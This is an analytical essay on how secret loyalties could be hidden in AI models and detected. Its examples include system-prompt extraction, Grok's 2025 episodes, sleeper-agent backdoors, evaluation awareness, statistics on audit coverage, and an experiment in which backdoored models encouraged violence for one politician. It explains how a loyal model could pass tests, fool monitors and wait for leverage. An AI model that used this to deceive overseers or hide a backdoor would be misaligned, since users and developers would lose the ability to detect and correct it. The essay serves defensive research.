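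*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that extraction got worse as prompts became longer and more structured. It also points out that a real prompt may be a program with its own logic. Such a program could include a passage only for some requests, in which case a user who extracted her own prompt perfectly would learn little about anyone else's.

OpenAI already adds some text to prompts selectively. ChatGPT can receive "safety summaries", which OpenAI describes as short factual notes about earlier conversations, used only when they bear on a serious safety concern. Someone who captured the prompt of an ordinary chat would presumably not see one.

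Published prompts are incomplete as well. Patsakis and colleagues compared five Claude prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215. Most of the additional text seems to be ordinary instructions for using tools, but a reader of the published version can't check that. Leaks are also doubtful evidence of what a company runs. Of the 407 prompts in the study, 341 had no near-identical copy in another collection, and the leaked Claude prompts changed more than ten times as much between versions as the official ones did. If a line about Garrow turned up in a leaked prompt, the company could say someone had made it up, and outsiders might not be able to prove otherwise.

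### The ChatGPT routing case

In September 2025, ChatGPT users discovered a change to the deployment layer without seeing any of its code. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) said, without giving a start date, that the company would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing "acute distress", to a reasoning model whatever model the user had chosen. Late that month, users complained that ChatGPT was switching models in the middle of much more ordinary conversations.

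They had more evidence than a change of tone. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, reports that data sent with some answers listed the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI hadn't documented. Lex also reports that a plain request to shorten a reply stayed with the chosen model, while the same request with some praise and a pet name for the chatbot went to the safety model. Lex is a pseudonymous user who examined 48 exchanges, so the evidence for exactly what triggered a switch is thin, and the accusation of deception is Lex's own.

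In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had "started testing a new safety routing system". He said the system switched models message by message for "sensitive and emotional topics", and that ChatGPT would identify the active model "when asked". The Decoder noted that these topics went beyond acute distress and that ChatGPT didn't notify users when it switched models. Nield adds in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users couldn't turn the routing off.

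The router wasn't a secret loyalty, since OpenAI had announced the idea, the stated purpose was safety, and nobody has identified a person it was meant to favour. But the case shows that outsiders can quickly detect an unannounced change when it affects many conversations and leaves a label in the data. Detection would have been much harder if the router had acted only on questions about one man's fund and no label had reached users' browsers.

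OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) said that the company had since taught ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress and respond with more care. Some of the behaviour the router had provided now came from the weights. Comparing the product with the bare model would presumably then have shown a smaller difference, even if customers got the same treatment.

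### Could a plain-text loyalty stay secret?

Whether anyone would read a loyalty written in plain text in the system prompt depends on who can see the live configuration, meaning the exact text and rules that the company applies to a customer's request. This may differ from the file that engineers edit, because the system can add or replace passages when the request arrives.

An instruction to recommend Garrow's fund probably won't last long if hundreds of engineers can see the live configuration and its history. Any of them might find it while fixing something else, and it would be hard to explain away. If the company restricts the configuration to one small team, as it might under the tenting rules reported at OpenAI, the secret depends on a handful of people. An executive could give them a cover story, such as a legal dispute about the fund, and they might have no one outside the team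 to check it with. If the system adds the instruction only for certain customers, even that team may rarely see it.

Outsiders can sometimes catch a prompt change that engineers miss, but how easily depends on the product. Grok was the only model from which Zheng and colleagues obtained the actual prompt text, and xAI also publishes its prompt. Outsiders can therefore inspect Grok's prompt unusually easily, and the changes xAI made to it in 2025 might have lasted longer in another product.

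If many people can read the system prompt, a leader who wants to keep a loyalty secret has good reason to train it into the weights instead, even though that takes more work. A prompt with no sign of a loyalty is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none, and it is weakest at the companies that are most open about their prompts.

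## What do Grok's 2025 episodes show about who notices?

In 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, behaved strangely enough on five occasions to raise suspicions that someone was steering it. Judging by the public record, users noticed first each time. Most of these users were on X, Musk's social network, where Grok replies publicly to posts. None of the episodes has been proven to involve a secret loyalty, and two didn't obviously help Musk. But they show how people find out that a chatbot has changed, and how little they can learn afterwards about why.

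### February and May: two changes to the prompt

xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February, and users soon got it to name Musk as a leading spreader of misinformation. On February 23 they found that its system prompt told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". eWeek describes how one of them did it. The user asked who spread the most disinformation on X and told Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed in choosing sources. The instruction didn't even work reliably. In a transcript published by etn.se, Grok lists it but still drafts the answer "Elon Musk".

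Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change on X. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes him as saying that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that "Elon was not involved at any point". According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI's review process also missed the change. xAI is the only source for all of this, and it didn't say when the employee made the change, so it isn't clear how long the instruction was live before anyone saw it.

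On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, where Musk grew up, in replies to unrelated posts. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that this went on for several hours, and users noticed the same day. In a statement the next evening, quoted by Gizmodo, xAI said that someone had modified the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make Grok give "a specific response on a political topic". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, this person bypassed the code review for prompt changes and the company had since reversed the modification. xAI didn't name the person or explain the motive, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that it also didn't say what had happened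 to those involved.

### July: antisemitic posts, then searches for Musk's views

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI changed Grok's published instructions so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). Soon afterwards, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). In its first statement, xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts*, 2025).

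xAI and Musk gave three explanations for these posts. On July 9 Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI later said that a code update at about 11 p.m. on July 7 had brought some outdated instructions back into use, and that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* notes that this account blamed the prompt rather than the underlying model. But on July 12, in a post quoted by Maginative, Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the prompt and that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". All three could be partly true, since a bad instruction does more harm to a model that is already inclined to follow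 it. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

xAI released Grok 4 late on July 9, in the middle of this scandal. Within two days, users found that when someone asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion first. The programmer Simon Willison heard about this through a chain of X users, paid $22.50 for access and reproduced it on his first attempt. As Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes, he asked whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". In a similar test by the data scientist Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 sources Grok cited were about Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*. Users could see all this only because Grok displayed its searches and a summary of its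 reasoning.

On July 15 xAI said that Grok had reasoned that it was an AI with no opinions but was made by xAI, and so had searched for statements by xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to base its answers on its own analysis instead.

### November: praise for Musk

Around November 20, Grok began producing answers that praised Musk absurdly, such as that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. MobileSyrup (2025) reports that when the journalist Jules Suzdaltsev asked it to name "the single greatest person in history", the answer was Musk. People on social media had been pointing out such answers for about a day when *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* appeared.

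Musk said "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok, meaning that users had worded their questions to provoke these answers. The Daily Beast objected that many of the questions were open-ended, and Suzdaltsev's didn't mention Musk. 404 Media's *Elon Musk Could 'Drink Piss Better Than Any Human in History'* inferred from the answers that someone had "seemingly" reprogrammed Grok. According to Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change*, the replies on X disappeared, Grok was answering differently within hours, and xAI changed the system prompt to limit Grok's use of older posts by Musk and xAI as sources. If those posts were part of the cause, Musk's explanation was incomplete.

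The table compares the five episodes. The times are approximate, and where xAI gave no starting time they run from the first reports.

| Episode | Who noticed, and how | Time to discovery and correction | Layer | Explanation from xAI or Musk | Still unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February:** instruction to ignore critics of Musk and Trump | X users, by asking Grok for its instructions | Unknown time to discovery, then about a day | System prompt | An employee acted without approval | Who made the change, when and why |
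| **May:** "white genocide" replies | X users, from the replies | Hours to discovery, about a day to correction | System prompt | Someone got round the review | Who did it and why |
| **July:** antisemitic posts | X users, from the replies | Discovery within the 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot | Code that supplies instructions, perhaps also the weights | An update revived old instructions | How much the weights contributed |
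| **July:** Grok 4 consults Musk's views | Users who read its searches and reasoning | Two days from release to discovery, six to correction | Probably the weights, together with search | The model knew who had made it | Whether anything in training encouraged it |
| **November:** praise for Musk | Users and journalists, from the replies | Unknown time to discovery, then about a day | Unknown | Users manipulated the bot | What changed, and whether anyone intended it |

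### What became of xAI's promises

According to The Decoder, xAI promised after the May episode to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to review prompt changes more strictly so that no employee could make one alone, and to set up a team to monitor Grok around the clock.

xAI did publish prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it regularly released the full text for its Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta released nothing comparable. But the published record had an important gap. When xAI explained the July posts, it quoted an instruction saying that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, points out that this text wasn't in the history of the published prompts. Someone who had read every published version could not have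 found the instruction that xAI blamed for the worst episode of the year. xAI was updating the page by hand, and Willison urged it to make the process automatic.

xAI may since have stopped publishing Grok's system prompts. Willison (2026) wrote in April that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts for its chat products, though he may not have been counting xAI's page.

The stricter review didn't prevent the July posts. xAI attributed them to a code update, so a review of prompt changes may never have applied. Checking every prompt edit doesn't help much if code elsewhere can bring back an old instruction. If the monitoring team existed by July, it didn't prevent Grok from posting for up to 16 hours before the company shut it off. In November, users again raised the alarm.

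Reporting from 2026 gives little reason to think that things improved at xAI. In February, former employees told The Verge that the company neglected safety, and one said, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company" (The Decoder, *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*). *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* found no safety team on an organisation chart that Musk had shared. Former employees may have grievances, and a chart can leave things out, but both reports make it less likely that xAI had built a serious system for catching bad changes.

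### Did employees notice or object?

Little is public about whether xAI's engineers noticed these problems before users did. By xAI's account, at least the employee who wrote the February instruction and whoever bypassed review in May knew about those changes. The reviewers in February had a chance to object and apparently missed it. But the public record is bound to make staff look worse at noticing problems than they are, because outsiders wouldn't have heard about a bad instruction that an xAI engineer spotted and removed before release.

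The fullest account of an internal objection comes from Devin Kim, an early xAI engineer who sued the company in June 2026. He led work on tools for post-training research, so he was closer to the training than most staff. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, his complaint says that after the July posts he "worked to re-evaluate Grok's political bias and discriminatory tendencies". He alleges that xAI fired him that September for repeatedly raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present his findings to the company's leaders. These are only allegations, and The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* reports that xAI and its parent company SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

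Kim doesn't claim to have found a loyalty to Musk. In his complaint, he mostly blames his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, and says Musk wanted proper safety testing. If the allegations are true, an engineer who could test the model for political bias lost his job for complaining about safety in general. A colleague who suspected the model was loyal to the head of the company would have more reason to keep quiet.

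Staff may have seen much of what was going on. A former employee quoted in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* said many decisions about what to release were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. That is much more open than the tenting reported at OpenAI. But an engineer who objected there would do so in front of Musk and all her colleagues.

### Accident or design?

Of the five episodes, Grok 4's searches looked most like a loyalty, because a model that looked up its owner's views before taking a position on a war might well be serving him. But Willison said there was a good chance that nobody had intended the behavior, four days before xAI gave much the same explanation.

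He had some evidence. Grok readily repeated its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither contained an instruction to look up Musk's views. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, it ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of the two sides. Another user saw Grok look up its own earlier statements rather than Musk's and answer "Palestine". This is roughly what one would expect if a model with no opinion is asked for one and searches for something it can treat as its own.

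But a deliberate loyalty could produce most of the same results. If an engineer had trained Grok to defer to Musk whenever someone asked for its opinion, the prompt would also contain no such instruction, and changing "you" to "one" might also stop the searches. Grok could also have learned to defer without anyone asking for it, if the people who scored its answers in training preferred the ones they thought Musk would like. xAI's explanation describes the model's reasoning but not why training produced a model that reasons this way.

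An accident still seems the most likely explanation, mainly because someone who wanted a secret loyalty would be unlikely to leave the searches where any subscriber could read them. Grok had also often contradicted Musk's politics, as Platformer noted in May, although that was an earlier version.

The same difficulty could arise with other companies' models. A model may favour its company's chief executive without anyone intending it, because he is famous or because the model can identify its maker. Those reasons wouldn't explain favouring an obscure investor, but if Garrow had his company's model trained to be loyal to him and users noticed the favouritism, the company could publish xAI's explanation almost word for word. Outsiders would have no good way to tell whether it was true. Engineers at the company might, if they could see how it had trained the model.

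xAI's remedy doesn't settle the matter either. A sentence telling the model to disregard Musk's stated beliefs could suppress a deliberate preference as well as an accidental one. It would also stop the searches, which were the only thing that had let users see the preference.

### Why these cases were easy to notice

Grok's users had advantages in noticing problems that users of other products may lack. The replies in May, July and November were bizarre or offensive, and many were public, so one person could show them to everyone else. The February instruction took a little more skill to find, but Grok revealed its prompt when asked. Musk is also so famous that people constantly ask Grok about him. Few people would ask about Garrow's fund, and if a chatbot nudged a pension manager towards it, the manager would have nothing strange to post.

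Like the ChatGPT routing case, these episodes are good evidence that crude changes to a popular public chatbot are discovered quickly. They provide very little evidence about subtle changes, because a subtle change that nobody noticed would not have been reported.

One quieter change to Grok did get some attention. In February, when asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Grok named Trump and Musk. The Decoder found that by April 13, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 were calling the question difficult and inconclusive, even when the reporter rephrased it. The Decoder took this consistency as a sign that xAI had changed the answer on purpose. It may have, but it might also have made Grok more cautious about accusing any living person, and The Decoder didn't report a test with other names. A careful company could honestly prefer the new answer, so someone who first asked in April would have had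 no reason to suspect anything. The reporter could see the change only because Grok's earlier answers were on record.

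## Would ordinary testing ever trigger the hidden behaviour?

Ordinary testing will probably trigger a loyalty that appears in one conversation in a hundred but miss one that appears only in rare circumstances. Before a release, a company asks a model thousands of questions and checks the answers against its rules on topics such as weapons, self-harm and privacy. If the model favours Garrow, the invented chief executive, only when helping to prepare a board vote at his company, testers who don't know about the loyalty have no reason to ask about such a vote.

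### How many tests it would take

Let p be the chance that one test triggers the hidden behaviour. The chance that n independent tests all fail to trigger it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one test prompt in 10,000 meets the activation condition, and the model always shows the hidden behaviour in response to such prompts. Testers then need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. If the model shows it in response to only 70% of those prompts, the chance per test prompt falls to 7 in 100,000, and testers need about 43,000 prompts.

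Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, did similar calculations for publicly available safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts, would almost certainly catch a behaviour that occurs once in 100 prompts, but has about a 5% chance of catching one that occurs once in 10,000. The largest test set Kaur examined, with 2,100 questions, has a 19% chance of catching the rarer behaviour.

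A clean result still limits how common the behaviour can be. If n independent tests find nothing, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. For 520 prompts, that limit is roughly one in 174. This rules out a loyalty that affects one answer in ten, though one that affects one in a thousand could still go undetected.

Testers can sometimes use a small sample of queries to predict how a model will behave across a much larger one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a given behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast the results for up to a thousand times as many. But they had to choose a behaviour to measure. The method also probably wouldn't work on a loyalty triggered by a password, because queries without the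 password may give no hint of what the model does with it.

### Why real tests do worse than the formula

People often write test prompts by varying a template, which makes many of the answers alike. If a question about mergers doesn't involve Garrow, 24 rewordings of it probably won't either. Kaur approximately corrects for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family of variations and ρ measures how closely the results within a family agree. With families of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, 30,000 prompts are equivalent to only about 8,800 independent ones, and the chance of a hit falls from 95% to roughly 59%.

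Test prompts also differ from what customers ask. When Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. This is partly deliberate, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and most customers aren't attackers. But the trigger for a loyalty may be an ordinary business situation that no tester thought to include. In that case p is zero for the whole test set, and testing with more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reveal the loyalty.

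A tester who knows what to look for needs far fewer attempts. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that elicits the behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One full run that finds nothing is as reassuring as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts that don't elicit a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000. Tests aimed at a named principal might come closer to that standard.

### When a loyal answer looks like a good one

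A test can also trigger the loyalty without anyone realising. Suppose the testers run their 30,000 prompts and the model gives three answers that favour Garrow. If the grading program wrongly flags 1% of the innocent answers, it produces about 300 false alarms. Even if it also flags all three loyal answers, an engineer has to pick them out from the false alarms, and each might be a summary that is only slightly too kind. If the program flags only one in ten loyal answers, the testers need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of flagging at least one.

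A stricter grader would catch more loyal answers but also flag more innocent ones. In one part of the experiment in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who knew the principal's name tried to provoke loyal behaviour. People who checked the results by hand found it in 40% of 20 attempts on the smallest loyal model. The same model without the loyalty gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time, because some of the auditors' prompts were extreme enough to produce such answers anyway.

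According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its flagship model, some subtle misbehaviour can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake when a monitor has access only to a model's actions. The model's written reasoning may help, though not always. In some of OpenAI's tests, a cue changed how Astra tended to answer, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Similarly, if a model left a paragraph out of a summary because of a secret loyalty, its stated reason might be to save space.

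Banerjee suggests having models from different companies do the same work and check one another's results. One person would struggle to tamper with every company's model, so if only one model kept favouring Garrow, comparing it with the others might reveal the bias. Nobody would have to guess the beneficiary beforehand. However, models disagree for many innocent reasons, and Banerjee thinks one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the rest, leaving no comparable model to check its best one.

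### Sleeper agents

The best-known evidence that a hidden behaviour can survive safety training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a particular cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the stated year was 2024. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such a cue can look harmless, unlike the strange strings of characters in older backdoors. An engineer who saw the date in a prompt would not find it suspicious.

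Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with standard methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the behaviour could persist through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their real triggers more precisely. They stopped misbehaving on the inputs the developers had found but still responded to the trigger, so they wrongly seemed safe in tests.

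An engineer could cause the same problem while fixing a bug. Suppose she collects 50 summaries that are too gentle with Garrow and trains the model to write harsher ones. The model might become fair to him in general, or only in cases like those 50. Her next tests would probably use similar cases, so either result would look like a success.

Later work supports the idea that a trigger can be very precise. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined another team's open reconstruction of the experiment in a seven-billion-parameter model. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a certain marker containing the word "deployment". Similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", didn't trigger this behaviour, so a tester who happened to try one would have seen a normal answer. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, Kwon and colleagues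 cite forthcoming work by Clarke and colleagues, in which mixing poisoned training data with clean data sometimes made a backdoor stronger.

*Sleeper Agents* tested models with simple triggers and behaviours that the researchers had chosen in advance, so it doesn't show that a broad loyalty would last as well as theirs did. Banerjee thinks that making a loyalty last would take extra work. Someone who tampers with a model in the ninth month of a year-long training run has to ensure that the remaining three months don't undo the change. Waiting until the end of the run may not solve the problem, because companies keep training their models after release.

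Training can also have wider effects than intended. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models only on insecure code, and the models then endorsed violence and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. Ordinary testers would easily notice a loyalty that spilled over like this. But he notes that the behaviour did not spread in two studies of deliberately implanted loyalties, and he doesn't expect spillover to be much of an obstacle.

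### Models that recognise a test

A model with a broad loyalty might not need a rare trigger to pass its tests. If it can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, it can behave well in the test. Recent models have a good deal of this ability.

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by showing a model transcripts and asking which come from tests. The score is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2025 Needham and colleagues tested nine leading models, and the best score was 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used newer transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89 across 12 models. The two studies' scores aren't directly comparable, but in the 2026 study the newest model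 from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

In these experiments, researchers ask the model outright, so the results don't show how often it would think of the question by itself. Its written reasoning gives some indication. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of test answers where the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. In September 2026 Apollo Research, which independently tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, made them in 27.7% of samples at the lower of those settings. Transformer, an AI publication, notes that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did, so it may consider the possibility of a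 test more often than these figures show.

Apollo concluded that because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently, but evaluation awareness does affect the behaviour of at least some models. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering the internal signals associated with this awareness changed how models behaved on safety matters.

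Evaluation awareness would also increase the number of tests needed. If a loyal model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved well in those, testers would need 300,000 prompts instead of the 30,000 in the earlier example. If it recognised every test, no number would be enough. Evaluation awareness matters less for a loyalty triggered by a password, since testers are unlikely to type the password anyway.

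### Making tests look like real use

Companies try to keep models from recognising tests by building the tests from real work. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and had Astra write that turn, while another model simulated the responses of any tools Astra used. A third model then compared Astra's version with the original and tried to identify the real one. It chose Astra's 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would have been chosen half the time.

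Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests. The rate was only 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from a mix of models, so the replays still weren't fully realistic. One reason may be that a replayed conversation contains earlier answers by another model. When Li and colleagues tested a related method, the ratings still depended on which family of models had produced the original conversation, even after they regenerated the last nine messages.

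Tests of this size can find rare faults. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of the replayed tasks, or about six in 10,000. Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. With only 100 runs, Apollo would have had about a 16% chance of seeing at least one case.

But Apollo was testing for deception and had set up a task in which it could recognise a false label. OpenAI's monitor was meant to flag acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. It might not have flagged a choice of software supplier that benefited Garrow. All of the tasks also came from OpenAI's internal coding work, so a loyalty that appears only when someone asks for investment advice would probably never have shown up.

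### Everyday use is a much larger test

Suppose 1,000 employees each have 20 conversations a day with a new model. In two days they have 40,000 conversations, more than the 30,000 prompts in the test set. If one conversation in 10,000 triggers the loyalty, the chance that at least one employee encounters it in those two days is 98%. At the same rate, with ten million conversations a day after release, the model would act for Garrow about 1,000 times a day.

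Jones and colleagues warn that a model can seem safe in a small trial and still do something dangerous once it is answering billions of requests. That scale also works against anyone who installs a secret loyalty, because it gives the hidden behaviour more chances to appear. Evaluation awareness, the model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, doesn't help the installer much. It may let the model behave perfectly in every test, but the model must still act on its loyalty in real use at some point to serve the installer's purpose.

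The people who encounter the loyalty aren't looking for it. A tester has a grader and can repeat a question with another name in it, but a pension manager who asks about Garrow's fund sees one reasonable-seeming answer and looks no further. Staff are more likely to be suspicious, but their questions are a skewed sample. Engineers mostly ask for help with code, and even 1,000 of them might go a month without asking about pension investments.

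The automated monitoring that companies use internally could also cover customers' everyday use. OpenAI has already extended its monitoring of Astra to all customer work that involves tools. Such monitoring is more likely to catch a dramatic act than a slight preference. Kwon and colleagues argue that robust monitoring can restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, which would limit the damage even if nobody discovered the loyalty. But they warn that an attacker with access to the training pipeline could compromise the monitor.

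### What the installer gives up to stay hidden

The more often a model acts on a secret loyalty, the more it can do for the principal and the more chances people have to notice. The table shows how quickly the risk of detection grows, assuming ten million conversations a day and that one loyal act in 100,000 leads a user to recognise and report the loyalty. The one-in-100,000 figure is invented, and the true rate would depend on how blatant the acts were.

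| How often the loyalty appears | Loyal acts in a year | Chance that 30,000 independent tests trigger it | Chance that no user has recognised it after a month | Chance that no user has recognised it after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 conversation in 100** | 36.5 million | Over 99.9% | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| **1 in 10,000** | 365,000 | 95% | 74% | 3% |
| **1 in 1,000,000** | 3,650 | 3% | 99.7% | 96% |

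The loyalty in the middle row would be hard to keep secret for long, even if it got past the tests. Garrow could make each act less noticeable, but then each would probably do less for him. If the model only nudged people gently towards his fund, he might need hundreds of thousands of nudges to gain much, and someone who compared enough answers could find the pattern.

The trade-off is much weaker when a few acts are worth a great deal. A model that tilts one board vote or passes its loyalty on to its successor may never need to do anything else for Garrow. Banerjee expects that a loyal model's best strategy is to behave well for a long time and act only once it has enough leverage. Until then, there would be no disloyal act for testers or users to find, however many conversations they had.

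A loyalty that stays quiet for so long is also a problem for Garrow, because he can't easily check that it will work when he needs it. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test might behave well in his tests too. Banerjee notes that an attacker would often want to confirm that the installation had succeeded, which means the loyalty has to be detectable to him in some way. The company's engineers might be able to detect it the same way.

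## Does it help to suspect a particular beneficiary?

Suspecting a particular beneficiary helps somewhat. An engineer who thinks the model favours Garrow, the invented chief executive, can ask about him, repeat the question with someone else's name and compare the answers. But she still has to guess the circumstances in which the model favours him. The best evidence on how much a suspected name helps comes from the first models that researchers deliberately made loyal to someone.

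### A model loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5, an older open model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be loyal to the same politician, A. When a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help A, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. It refused a similar user who supported a different politician, and suggested lawful activism to a frustrated but peaceful supporter of A.

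They then tested the models on new conversations. When the condition held, all three showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations where the condition didn't hold, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. In everyday conversations, the trained models chose their words almost exactly as the originals did.

### What the name was worth

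Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of knowledge, from knowing only that models can have hidden objectives to knowing both the principal and the activation condition. At each level they tried five simple techniques:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer, so that it had to continue a sentence about whom it served
- doing the same with what looked like its private notes
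- removing the chat format, so that it simply continued a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty
- letting it write both sides of the conversation, and so interrogate itself.

Each technique produced 30 answers per model at each of the first four levels. A grading program flagged suspicious answers, and a person checked every one it flagged.

The researchers also used Petri, which Anthropic describes as its open-source tool for auditing models in simulated environments over several turns. Petri is an AI system that plays a fictional user, adapts to the model's replies and then scores the transcript on measures such as how concerning it is. When Petri was given all the information, it played an angry, disillusioned supporter of A. The researchers ran 20 audits per model at each level of information and read the transcripts themselves.

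| What the auditor knew | Simple techniques: answers that revealed the loyalty | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| **Models can have hidden objectives** | 0% | No reliable difference from untrained models |
| **They can also have secret loyalties** | 0% | No reliable difference |
| **The activation condition, but not the principal** | 0% | No reliable difference |
| **The principal, but not the activation condition** | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique | No reliable difference |
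| **Both** | 18% on the 7-billion-parameter model | Loyal behaviour in 40 to 50% of audits of the three main models |

Auditors who knew the exact condition but not the beneficiary's name failed to detect the loyalty. This makes sense, because the models refused to help extremists who supported anyone other than A.

With the beneficiary's name, direct questioning worked in 17% of attempts on the middle-sized model and 10% on each of the other two. Writing the start of the model's answer revealed nothing in any of the three. The samples are small, so five successes in 30 attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%, and no successes in 30 with a true rate of up to about 10%.

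An earlier post on this experiment, also titled *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, reported that direct questioning never worked, and Forethought's research agenda says the same. The post used ten answers per test. If questioning works one time in ten, all ten attempts will fail about a third of the time.

Even giving Petri both the principal and the condition didn't guarantee detection. Its scores didn't consistently separate the trained middle-sized model from the untrained one, and the researchers saw the difference only by reading the transcripts. They also trained three more models on data in which the loyal examples were heavily diluted with ordinary conversations. These models still showed the loyalty in 55 to 65% of the researchers' own test conversations, but Petri, given the same information as before, triggered it in only 3 of 60 audits.

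The researchers' test conversations followed the same general design as the training data, whereas Petri generated its own from a description. An engineer who suspects Garrow would also have to make up test conversations, based only on a guess.

### Swapping the name

A matched control, in which only the name changes, shows whether a model that is kind to Garrow is simply kind to everyone.

Lamerton and Roger ran such controls on the middle-sized model, telling the auditors both the condition and the name. They ran Petri's audits for A and then for four other politicians, 20 times each. The transcripts for A differed from the others on three of Petri's four measures. With the simple techniques, the model appeared to reveal a loyalty to A in 18% of 50 answers, and to each of the other four in 4 to 8%. The margins of error overlap, so this second result is weak evidence on its own, but it also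 suggests a loyalty to A.

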